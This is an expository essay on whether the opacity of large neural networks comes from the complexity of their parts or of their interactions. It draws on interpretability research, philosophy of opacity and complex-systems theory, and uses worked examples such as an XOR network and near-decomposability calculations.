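# Why large neural networks are hard to interpret: complexity of the parts or of their interactions

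## What is being asked: parts, interactions and opacity

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and, as large language models, write text. Programmers write a training procedure rather than the rules for doing these tasks. The procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of internal numbers over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Developers don't need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases they don't understand them, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

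Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. Its difficulty can seem odd, because each step is close to school arithmetic and anybody who has the file can repeat every one. The parts of a network may be hard to understand, or each part may be easy and the difficulty may come from their interactions. The answer affects what researchers should do next, since better descriptions of single parts will not help much if the interactions are the obstacle. It also bears on whether a network is a complicated system, which people can understand piece by piece, or a complex one, which they cannot. Some of the disagreement is about what "part", "interaction" and "hard to understand" mean, since each has several meanings.

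### What a neural network computes

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe what it does. A neuron receives some numbers x1, x2 and so on, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, and adds up the results together with one further constant, the bias:

z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …

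It then passes z through a fixed function, the activation function, and the output is the neuron's activation. In the textbook's example, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5, and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a weighted sum of 0.87. The activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and it turns 0.87 into 0.70. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is simpler and perhaps the most common activation function. It leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0.

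Neurons are arranged in layers. In the standard design, each neuron takes in the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without the bend in the activation function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases (the network's parameters) using an algorithm called backpropagation, which calculates from the errors in the output how to change each of them.

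The standard architecture for large language models is an arrangement of layers called the transformer (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, a later draft of the same textbook). A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, an idea from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Two kinds of layer read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, each of which moves information from one token's stream into another's. Feed-forward layers consist of neurons like the ones above and process each token separately (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). At the end, the model converts the last token's stream into a probability for every possible next token.

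Every layer of a transformer only adds to the stream, so the result is a sum of contributions, but those contributions are not independent. A head in the twentieth layer reads a stream that the previous nineteen layers have altered, so what it adds depends on what they added.

Researchers who study the internals of networks often use three more terms. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents one property of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Ablation means removing or neutralising a part to see how the output changes.

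### Which kind of opacity is at issue

Philosophers have a word for the state of not being able to see how such a system works. A computer system is opaque, in the definition of Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, if some barrier stands in the way of knowledge or understanding about it. They list eight such barriers under three headings:

- **Socio-technical:** deliberate concealment, knowledge that has died out with the people who had it, and dependence on colleagues whose work one cannot judge.
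- **Analytical:** missing skills, missing tools, and a lack of time, money or computing power.
- **Architectural:** the system's complexity, and its use of representations foreign to humans.

Most of this list can be set aside here. A company may keep its model's weights secret, and a layperson may not know what a weight is, but even the company's own engineers, who have both the weights and the training, find the model hard to interpret. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets aside the same two barriers to concentrate on the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access. The architectural barriers and the lack of tools remain. The lack of tools is awkward to include, since a network may look hopelessly tangled only because nobody has yet built the right one. Mann and colleagues concede that the categories are not sharply separated here, because opacity from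 complexity is also opacity from the limits of human minds and could be classified as either.

Mann and colleagues describe complexity as having two dimensions, the number of elements in a system and the interactions between them. The millions of parameters in some networks belong to the first. The second includes non-linearity, which comes from a network's activation functions, and feedback loops, which occur in some kinds of network but not in a single pass through a transformer. The paper treats foreign representation as a separate barrier, with a mild and a severe form. In the mild form, a network has learned something that matches a human concept, such as "tree", but represents it as a pattern spread over many numbers, so interpreting it means matching the pattern to the concept. In the severe form, what the network has learned matches no human concept. Mann and colleagues point here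 to adversarial examples, inputs with subtle alterations that are meaningless to people but change a network's output.

The taxonomy supplies the terms of the question but doesn't answer it. It is a short paper for practitioners and offers no way to measure how much of a system's opacity comes from the number of elements and how much from their interactions. Even the division between the two is less clear than it looks. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, also splits complexity in two, into size and format, but includes relations in both. Size means the number of elements together with their mutual relations, and format means the types of element and how they relate.

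Creel's paper helps more, because it shows what somebody who has all the numbers may still not understand. She distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency) from knowing how the code carries it out (structural transparency) and from knowing what happened on a particular run. She points out that a person could follow thousands of neurons through the layers of a fairly small image classifier and correctly predict how it will label a new picture, but still not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed. For the same reason, she thinks a map of the components is of little use when they are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons.

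She also distinguishes two obstacles that people tend to confuse. The first is length, because checking a long computation line by line might take more than a lifetime. The second is that someone who verified every step might still not understand how the steps interact to produce the result.

### Three things that "complex parts" can mean

The claim that a network is hard to understand because its parts are complex may mean that it has a great many parts. Networks do, and this can make a model hard to understand even if the parts don't interact. One example is a model that only multiplies each of a million inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Each input's contribution is easy to look up and doesn't depend on the other inputs. Yet if the million contributions are all small and of similar size, no explanation shorter than the full list will be accurate. Still, it is odd to call the parts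 of such a model complex when the difficulty is just that there are too many to keep in view.

The phrase can also mean that the role of each part is unclear. The arithmetic that gives 0.70 for the neuron in the textbook example is fully known, but the formula doesn't specify what 0.70 represents. Researchers look at which inputs produce high activations and what the later layers do with them, and the answer may be a familiar concept or one of the foreign representations that Mann and colleagues describe. The difficulty here does lie in the single part, in the sense that a good description of it would be progress, but half of that description concerns the part's connections. The same neuron with the same incoming weights promotes an output if its outgoing weight is positive and suppresses it if the weight is negative.

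Or the claim may be that a part does different things in different contexts. For example, a neuron may push the output up in one sentence and down in the next, or matter a great deal when another neuron is active and not at all otherwise. This is a fact about an interaction, although it sounds like one about the neuron alone, and a line of algebra can show this.

Call the two parts A and B, and write f(both) for the output with both in place, f(A only) and f(B only) for the output with just one of them, and f(neither) for the output with both removed. The effect of A when B is present is f(both) − f(B only). The effect of A when B is absent is f(A only) − f(neither). If A does the same thing in both contexts, these are equal. If it does not, they differ by

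f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither).

This quantity is the interaction between A and B, the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. A and B therefore interact exactly when the effect of A depends on whether B is present. The expression is symmetric, so B changes the effect of A by the same amount as A changes the effect of B, and the context-dependence can't be assigned to either one alone.

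### A network small enough to check by hand

The standard small example is exclusive or (XOR), a logical function that takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. As Jurafsky and Martin recount, Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, an early kind of artificial neuron, cannot compute XOR. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 has to raise the output when x2 is 0 and lower it when x2 is 1, but a single weight on x1 can move the output in only one direction.

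Two neurons in a hidden layer are enough. The textbook gives a solution that comes down to

XOR = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

These are the four cases:

| x1 | x2 | First neuron: ReLU(x1 + x2) | Second neuron: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

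Neither neuron holds any mystery. The first counts how many inputs are on. The second is active only when both are. The interaction between the two inputs, meanwhile, is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Each input adds 1 on its own, so someone who had studied them one at a time would predict an output of 2 for the pair. The actual output is 0, so the interaction contributes −2, which cancels the entire prediction.

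The −2 comes from the second neuron. Over the four cases the first neuron gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is plain addition, so its interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The second gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, an interaction of 1, which its outgoing weight multiplies by −2. The entire interaction between the inputs therefore arises at the bend of one activation function, inside one neuron. Mann and colleagues locate non-linearity in the activation functions, a property of single elements, yet their taxonomy counts it as a kind of interaction. Both descriptions fit, because non-linearity is a property of the neuron and an interaction between whatever feeds the neuron.

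XOR also shows that interactions alone don't make a network opaque. The interaction here is as strong as it could be, yet the network is perfectly clear because it has only two neurons and four cases. The million-term sum has no interactions, but it is still opaque because nobody can take in all its terms. If interactions make large networks opaque, it must be because there are very many of them, because they follow no pattern that anyone has found, or because they involve large groups of parts at once.

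### Why the answer depends on the choice of units

The −2 is the interaction between the two inputs. Inputs are arguably not parts of the network, in which case the test should be on the neurons. To test them, we fix both inputs at 1 and ablate hidden neurons by setting their activations to 0. With both neurons in place, the output is 0. With only the first it is 2, with only the second it is −2, and with neither it is 0. The interaction is 0 − 2 + 2 + 0 = 0. The network and the formula are the same as before, but the neurons do not interact because the output is the sum of their contributions.

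The textbook's own drawing of the network also has a ReLU on the output. This does not change the four answers, since none of them is negative, but it does change the ablation. With only the second neuron in place, the output would be −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the interaction between the neurons becomes 0 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −2. The networks with and without the output ReLU therefore give the same answers on all four inputs, but their neurons interact only in the network with the ReLU.

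Whether the difficulty lies in the parts or their interactions also depends on what counts as a part. If the whole hidden layer is one part, it has nothing to interact with, so all the difficulty lies inside it. If the parts are directions in the hidden activations, one can choose "first neuron minus twice the second", which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The network then has a single feature, which equals its output. Treating single weights as the parts has the opposite result. Suppose a chain multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2. Setting either weight to 0 makes the output 0, so each weight alone contributes nothing. The interaction formula therefore assigns the entire output, six times the input, to the interaction, even though the chain is linear.

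Two other choices change the measured interaction even when the units stay fixed. One is the starting point. If the inputs to the XOR network go from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the outputs are 0, −1, −1 and −2 and the interaction is zero, because all four input pairs are on the same side of the bend. The other is the scale used to measure the output. Suppose two pieces of evidence each add 2 to a neuron's weighted sum, starting from 0. They do not interact in the sum. After a sigmoid, the four values are about 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is about −0.28, because the second piece of evidence has less room to raise a probability that is already high. So a claim that a model's parts interact strongly is incomplete without the units, the value that replaces a removed part, and the output that was measured.

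Researchers have not settled on which units to divide a large network into. Sharkey and colleagues explain why the obvious candidates, the components in the architecture diagram, work poorly. Single neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some work suggests that a language model's representations can be spread over several layers. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. They write that if every neuron stood for a single concept, understanding a network would be as tractable as describing all its neurons and their connections.

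The cat-and-car neuron helps clarify what "depends on the other parts" means. Its activation alone does not show whether there is a cat in the picture. Suppose a second neuron is active only for cars, and equally strongly. Subtracting its activation from the first neuron's gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a car. Someone who studies neurons one at a time will find the first neuron ambiguous and need to look at others to interpret it. But the two are combined by subtraction, so their interaction, by the formula, is zero. Needing to look at several neurons together is therefore weaker evidence for interaction than it seems. It may only mean that the neuron was the wrong unit, and that the cat direction and the car direction each have a steady role.

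That is the hope behind taking features as the units. Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They also define them as whatever a network would assign to individual neurons if it had enough neurons. Both definitions describe an ideal, and neither provides a procedure for recognising a feature. One common hypothesis, superposition, is that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the features overlap slightly and interfere with one another. If so, changing the units may remove some interactions and introduce others.

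The right unit also depends on who is asking and why. Mann and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that what counts as an element depends on context. Neurons may suit some computer scientists but be useless to the people who use the system. Facchini and Termine go further and treat opacity itself as relative to a purpose and a level of description. Their best example is the neuroscience of human vision, where researchers regard deep networks as *more* transparent than systems of explicit rules because a network shows how something built rather like a brain could see. An engineer who wants to know why a model failed on one input needs a finer description than a biologist who only wants to know what the model computes.

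Once researchers have chosen the units, the ablation and the output, the size of an interaction is a matter of fact, and two laboratories should get the same number. The dispute is over which units to use. Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that how to divide a network correctly is still a central open problem, and they add that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

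## Complicated and complex systems, and which description fits a neural network

Scientists have no agreed definition of a complex system. Estrada (2023), in *What is a Complex System, After All?*, quotes one paper in which a modern aeroplane is among the clearest examples of a complex system, and another in which a Boeing jet is complicated but not complex. The two papers use the word "complex" differently, and people can do the same when they ask whether a neural network is complicated or complex. The answer also depends on whether "network" means the finished network or the process that trains it, because the training process has properties that the finished network lacks.

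### Where the distinction comes from

Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation drew an early version of the distinction in *Science and Complexity* (1948), which classified the problems that science had and had not learned to solve. Some problems have only a few variables. Others, which he called problems of disorganised complexity, have a huge number and suit probability analysis. Problems of organised complexity fall between these, with a moderate number of variables, according to the introduction to the reprint by Weaver and Wirth. Averaging over the variables does not work for these problems because the relations between the variables matter.

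*Introduction to Complex Systems*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, points out that nobody can track all the particles in a bottle of water, but that statistics is enough to understand its temperature and pressure. The bottle is a good example of what Weaver called disorganised complexity, although the section does not use his term. A large neural network does not fit neatly into Weaver's scheme. Like the water, it has far more than a moderate number of variables. But training has adjusted every one of them, so we can learn very little about a network from its average weight.

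Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, was more interested in structure than in the number of variables. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that complex systems are often hierarchies of subsystems within subsystems, and that this structure makes them possible to understand. The physicist Philip Anderson published *More Is Different* in 1972. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that "different" refers to the new variables and rules that describe a large collection of parts and make most of the underlying detail irrelevant to prediction.

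Later authors mostly defined complex systems by listing their properties. Cynefin's *Cillier's list* reproduces the philosopher Paul Cilliers's list, which begins with a large number of elements, rich interactions, non-linear interactions, interactions of fairly short range, and loops through which an activity can affect itself. A transformer clearly has the first three. The fourth is doubtful, since the residual stream lets an early layer directly affect a very late one. Whether it has the fifth depends on whether one considers a single pass, text generation or training.

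In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) examined the properties usually attributed to complex systems and concluded that some are neither necessary nor sufficient and others are too vague to be useful. They proposed their own list of necessary conditions but warned that these may not be sufficient even together. Later accounts of their work differ on which properties they consider necessary. Estrada reports that non-linearity, feedback, spontaneous order and robustness all failed their test, yet he quotes their definition as including "robust organization". According to a review of Ladyman and Wiesner's later book, *What Is a Complex System?*, they treat feedback, spontaneous order and robustness as necessary. In both accounts, non-linearity is not required.

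Estrada proposes that a system is complex if the identity of the whole depends on the parts and the identity of the parts depends on the whole. This fits neural networks well, because a neuron's effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights. But the definition may be too broad. It also seems to cover the two-neuron network for exclusive or, whose second neuron cancels the unwanted sum only because its outgoing weight is −2, even though a reader can understand that whole network at a glance.

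Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, describes the people who study complexity, himself included, as "a rather motley crew" who do not share a view of reductionism, the strategy of explaining a whole through its parts. The ordinary contrast between "complicated" and "complex" is still useful. Hendrycks's textbook illustrates it with a toaster and a living cell. The toaster's few components have fixed positions and reliably set each other off when someone pushes the lever, while many processes in the cell depend on each other. The toaster is the complicated system, although the textbook's term is "mechanistic". A bigger machine of the same kind could be understood by the same method, though it would take longer.

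### Why "complex, therefore hard to understand" can be circular

Some AI safety researchers call neural networks complex systems to argue that attempts to control them can backfire. A road built to relieve congestion can attract new drivers, and a predator brought into a park to deal with an invasive species can also eat the native ones. They blame these failures on feedback and on behaviour that no single component accounts for. They think neural networks will produce similar failures because their parts adapt to one another during training, new abilities appear as the networks grow, and several parts may do the same job. Hendrycks and Hiscott have since used the same view to argue against mechanistic interpretability.

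Drivers change their routes after the road opens, but a trained network's weights stay the same when a researcher examines it. The traffic analogy therefore works for a network in training, or for a deployed model together with its users, whose behaviour changes. It is weaker as an argument that nobody can work out what a fixed set of weights computes.

In Hendrycks's textbook, complex systems have properties that "cannot easily be derived from reductive analysis". Estrada quotes a stronger definition from a handbook, in which a complex system is too complicated for everyday common sense. If "complex" means this, then saying that networks are hard to understand because they are complex only repeats that they are hard to understand. Nor is calling them complex evidence that interpretability will fail, because we would have to know that it fails before we could apply the label.

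Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, give a definition that does not mention difficulty. The complexity of a behaviour is the length of its description, and for a system with N possible behaviours it is at most

C = log₂ N.

A light bulb that can be on or off has two possible behaviours, so its complexity is one bit. For more complicated systems, the result depends on which behaviours are counted. For example, a computer that answers a multiple-choice question with four options needs only two bits to give its answer, but its real task is to answer any such question, and the number of ways to respond to all possible questions is enormous. Similarly, a language model needs less than 16 bits to pick one token from 50,000, but a description of the model has to cover its choice after every possible text.

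Description length also depends on the level of detail, which Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call scale. They compare a human being with a gas made of the same molecules. A description that includes the position of each molecule is longer for the gas, because its molecules can be almost anywhere. At the scale of everyday perception, a few numbers such as temperature and pressure describe the gas, but the human still needs a long description. A cannonball is simple at every scale, because the position and movement of the whole determine those of its parts. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam consider a system complex if its description grows gradually as more detail is included, as the human's does.

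This definition leaves open whether complex systems are hard to understand, and the same question applies to neural networks. The number of parameters does very little to settle it, because a network with random weights takes as many numbers to write down as a trained network of the same size but does nothing of interest. The answer depends on how much the description of the trained network can be shortened by leaving out some detail, and on how well the shorter description still predicts what the network does.

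### Seven criteria and three objects

People who call a neural network complex may mean a trained network that computes one output, a language model that writes a text token by token, or the training process. The table below applies the usual criteria to each. A "yes" on the last criterion, near-decomposability, would make the system less complex in the sense that makes it hard to interpret, because it would be easier to understand piece by piece.

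| Criterion | Computing one output | Generating text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Yes, from the activation functions and attention | Yes, and the choice of a token adds a sudden jump | Yes, each weight's change depends on other weights |
| Feedback | No, in a feed-forward network | Yes, each chosen token becomes part of the next input | Yes, the weights determine the error, which changes the weights |
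| Emergence, as a shorter description that still predicts | Open, with candidates for particular tasks | Open | Some evidence that networks reorganise internally |
| Self-organisation | No, the weights are already in place | Doubtful | Arguable, since nobody sets the weights but one measure of error steers them all |
| Distributed function | Often | Often, and the work can extend over many tokens | Yes, one example can change a great many weights |
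| Sensitivity to small changes | Yes, for some inputs | Yes, one different token changes every later input | Yes, to starting weights and to data |
| Near-decomposability | Open, and dependent on the choice of units | Passes share little new information, but it can have large effects | Open, though the error connects all the weights |

All three columns have nonlinearity, so it can't explain why one would be harder to understand than another. Nonlinearity also isn't enough to make a system complex, because the exclusive-or network is nonlinear but not complex.

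The columns differ clearly on feedback. A single pass through the network has none, because every connection points forward. When a language model generates text, however, the program adds each chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an early choice can affect hundreds of later ones. This feedback passes through the text and does not change the weights.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, notes that a network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Developers usually add randomness when the model picks a token, and small rounding differences between computers can also affect the output, but neither changes the weights. A researcher can fix the input and record every activation in a single pass, repeating this as often as necessary.

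Sensitivity to small changes is more a matter of degree. The standard demonstration is the logistic map, a one-line formula from population biology in which each value x gives the next value as 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is about 0.530. Starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. Small differences need repeated steps to grow like this, and a single pass through the network has only as many steps as the network has layers. Adversarial examples show that that many steps can be enough. In text generation, the number of steps grows with every token, so two nearly identical runs have far more opportunity to diverge, though they may not.

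Functions in trained networks are often distributed across many parts. Havlík's example is the ability to recognise cats, which he attributes to the whole network because it is spread over the weights and no single neuron or layer has it. This makes the ability harder to find, but it doesn't by itself imply strong interactions. The contributions might simply add up, as in a linear model with a million small terms, which is opaque even though its terms don't interact.

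Self-organisation is perhaps the hardest to judge. The term usually means that order arises from the interactions of the parts without central control. A trained network doesn't become more organised during a single pass, because its organisation is already in the weights. That organisation develops during training, and no programmer decides what each neuron should do. But training adjusts every weight to reduce a single measure of error, which the developers chose. This is a form of central control that a flock of starlings doesn't have.

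By these criteria, training best fits the description of a complex system, and a single forward pass fits it least. Mechanistic interpretability mostly studies the trained network, so arguments based on the complexity of training apply to it only indirectly.

### What follows from the complexity of training

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, by the philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026), makes the most thorough case about training. It distinguishes prediction opacity, not knowing what patterns in the world a trained network has encoded, from learning opacity, not understanding how the network's weights developed during training. Its argument concerns learning opacity in supervised feed-forward networks, where the training examples come with correct answers. It treats training as a dynamical system, a state that changes over time according to a rule. The state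 is the full set of weights, the rule is the training algorithm, and the data serve as the environment.

In the usual rule, each step changes each weight by

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the error with respect to that weight),

where ε, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the steps. The slope depends on the current values of the other weights, and this is where the feedback comes from. A chain of two weights is enough to see it. Suppose the chain multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2, the input is 1, and the correct output is 7. The output is 6, and the squared error is (7 − 6)² = 1. The slope for the first weight is −2 × (7 − 6) × 2 = −4, in which the final 2 is the value of the second weight. The slope for the second weight is −2 × (7 − 6) × 3 = −6, in which the 3 is the value of the first. With a learning rate of 0.05 the weights become 3.2 and 2.3,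 and the output becomes 7.36. It has overshot, so at the next step both weights shrink, each by an amount that depends on the new value of the other. The chain itself is linear in its input, but its training is not.

Large networks have billions of weights related in this way. According to Stein and Raidl, the feedback is a likely reason researchers struggle to find a usable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of statistical inference, including poorly defined concepts and results that others can't reproduce.

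There is also evidence that training a neural network is sensitive to its starting point and its data. Developers draw the initial weights at random from a distribution. Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2015 that a network could fail to learn a classification task with one distribution and succeed with another that differed in a single parameter. Glorot and Bengio had earlier found differences of up to 12% in test error between ways of choosing the initial weights for networks with one activation function. Koh and Liang changed one training image in a way that people can't see, and the network trained with the altered image gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images.

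Stein and Raidl admit that it is debatable whether such changes to the distribution count as small. They also think the precise initial weights matter less than the distribution they come from. But Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as redrawing all the weights. These findings may be compatible. The choice of distribution affects performance, while two networks that start almost identically can end up with different weights and make different mistakes yet perform equally well on average.

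In weather forecasting, this kind of sensitivity limits what people can know, because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. Stein and Raidl say that training is different because researchers have the algorithm, the data and the initial weights, which together describe the process completely. Researchers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the general character of a training run without carrying it out and to steer it accordingly. They often choose the initial weights by guesswork.

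From this, Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is due to the structure of training, not cognitive limitation. This seems too strong, since pragmatic understanding is by definition something that scientists have or lack, and better theories or more experience could give them more of it. Stein and Raidl also suggest that reducing opacity without building interpretable algorithms from the start "might be a pipe dream". That may hold for learning opacity, but it does not follow for prediction opacity, because a sensitive and unpredictable process can produce something that is easy to understand. If someone trained two-neuron networks on exclusive or from many random starting points, it might be very hard to predict which runs would succeed, but anyone could check a successful network by hand.

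The two kinds of opacity are still connected. Stein and Raidl expect progress on learning to help with prediction, because training produces the trained network. If small accidents of training determine which mechanisms a network develops, an explanation of one network may not hold for another with the same design and data. Researchers would then have to repeat part of the work for each new model, but they might still be able to understand each one by studying its parts.

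### Emergence and the need for a shorter description

People often use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. They do not think a jump like this is enough for emergence. Some jumps become gradual when researchers use a measure that gives partial credit. Nobody would use the term for a program that improves suddenly because it only works once its last piece is in place.

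Their own minimum requirement for emergence is a coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed quantities with a few summary ones. The resulting description has to be shorter and still predict what the system does. Their example is fluid dynamics. A full molecular description needs the position and momentum of every particle, but an engineer can predict how water flows from bulk quantities such as pressure. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to understand, which is almost the reverse of everyday use, where an emergent ability is one that nobody can explain.

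Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two ways emergence arises. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases and crystals, large numbers of nearly identical parts follow simple rules, and their interactions produce complicated behaviour. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, economies and language models, take in a great deal of structure from an already complex environment, and learning or evolution adjusts their components individually. Averaging over water molecules loses little that matters because they are interchangeable. A network's weights are not interchangeable, so averaging over them may lose the structure they gained in training.

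Having many parts does not guarantee that a network has a shorter description. It may have one, as some other knowledge-in systems do. For example, a few rules about how each bird follows its neighbours can describe a flock, even though evolution shaped every bird in detail. To show that a network has such a description, researchers have to find summary quantities inside it and show that they predict its behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues also describe the opposite extreme, in which training gives the network an internal counterpart for every detail of the data and no summary forms. Such a network would be hard to understand because of how much it contains, whether or not its parts interacted strongly.

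Krakauer and colleagues regard the existing evidence as suggestive but incomplete. One candidate is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to form an internal representation of the board, which would be a compact summary of the moves so far. Another study described the same internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", which would be much less compact. Krakauer and colleagues are more persuaded by work in preparation by Guth and Ménard, in which the statistical pattern of a network's weights changes qualitatively at about the point where its error peaks and begins to fall again. They also cite Anthropic researchers' remark that only very large causal graphs seem to describe their model faithfully, which gives little reason to expect a short description.

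Havlík disagrees and holds that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent. His main reasons are that the abilities belong to the whole network, that they come from the cooperation of simple neurons, and that nobody can derive them from what each neuron does. The first two are also true of the exclusive-or network, in which neither neuron alone gives the right answer in all four cases. The third may be true of large networks at present, but it describes what people can do and is open to the circularity objection. Krakauer and colleagues' requirement is stricter and has the advantage that an experiment could show whether a network meets it.

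### Near-decomposability as a middle ground

Simon's idea is useful because it makes the difference between complicated and complex systems a matter of degree. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on the philosophy of social science, follows him in calling a system decomposable if its behaviour is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts, and nearly decomposable if the parts form groups that interact strongly inside each group and weakly between groups. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a passage from 2000 in which Augier and Simon describe the interactions within components as denser and more rapid than those between them. In a nearly decomposable system, people can study each group more or less on its own and add the connections between groups later, as a correction.

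A small example shows how one could measure this. Suppose a system has four parts, A, B, C and D, and each contributes 1 to the output on its own. The interaction between A and B adds 5, as does the one between C and D. Each of the other four pairs adds 0.1, and there are no other effects, so the total output is 4 + 10 + 0.4 = 14.4. Someone who studies each part alone will predict 4, less than a third of the total. Someone who studies A with B and C with D will find that each pair produces 7 and predict 14, which is off by less than 3%. The system is easy to understand when studied in these pairs, even though its interactions are strong.

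The result depends on how the parts are grouped. Someone who pairs A with C and B with D will get 2.1 from each pair, predict 4.2, and may well conclude that the whole is inexplicably more than the sum of its parts. The same could happen with a real network if the groups that matter don't line up with its neurons, heads and layers.

The number of weak interactions also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs instead of two, with the same interaction strengths. The pairs on their own produce 7,000. But there are now 1,998,000 weak interactions between parts of different pairs, and at 0.1 each they add 199,800, about 29 times what the pairs produce. If each weak interaction is instead equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, they mostly cancel, and the size of their sum is typically about 141, or 2% of what the pairs produce. Showing that each connection between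 groups is weak is therefore not enough, because one also has to know whether the weak effects reinforce each other or cancel.

Levin's *The Architect of Complexity* describes Simon's paper as interweaving near-decomposability with complexity, hierarchy and modularity. Simon thought near-decomposability was widespread and that this was fortunate. *Simon on complexity* (2013) quotes him calling it "a major facilitating factor enabling us to understand" complex systems. He thought that systems that are complex without being hierarchical might largely escape human understanding, because analyzing them would require following the interactions of all their elementary parts, which is more than people can remember or compute. This is close to the worry about large neural networks, and it doesn't depend on defining complexity as difficulty.

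Simon's reason for expecting hierarchies does not transfer easily to networks. According to the introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, evolution works much more efficiently if it builds complex systems from subsystems. Simon argued that stable intermediate forms can survive and later combine. Gradient-based training adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling a network from finished pieces, and the standard error measure does not penalise a connection between two otherwise separate mechanisms. Networks may still develop fairly independent groups of parts, perhaps because the tasks in their data are fairly independent, but Simon's argument doesn't guarantee this.

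Simon's commentators have raised other complications about societies and physical systems. Some parts belong to several groups at once. The essay on social science mentions trade unions, which play a role in politics but are not part of the state. A polysemantic neuron would be a similar case. In a non-linear system, a weak influence can also occasionally have a large effect. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny contribution from an unrelated group of neurons can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may depend on that choice. A measurement of near-decomposability should therefore cover many inputs and include the worst cases as well as the average.

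The largest practical difficulty is finding the groups. Four parts can form two pairs in only three ways, so researchers can try them all. Twenty parts can form two groups of ten in 92,378 ways, and a language model has billions of weights. If researchers divide a network into groups that turn out to interact strongly, the network may not be nearly decomposable, or it may be nearly decomposable under a division that nobody has tried.

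## What mathematics shows about units and combinations

The groups of parts that matter in a network may not line up with its neurons because of superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. The overlapping features affect each other in unwanted ways, which is called interference. Researchers had suspected for some time that networks use superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed it clearly in small trained networks.

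### Why there is room for extra features

The activations of a layer with d neurons are d numbers, which define a point in a d-dimensional space. A neuron in the next layer picks out a feature by taking a weighted sum of these numbers, called a dot product, with weights that point in the feature's direction. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. At most d directions can all be perpendicular to each other, so with more than d features, some of their directions must overlap.

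The overlap can be very small, though. The dot product of two random directions is a sum of d small terms that are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The chance that it is larger than some limit ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), and N directions form about N²/2 pairs. It follows that N directions with no overlap above ε must exist whenever

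N < e^(dε²/4).

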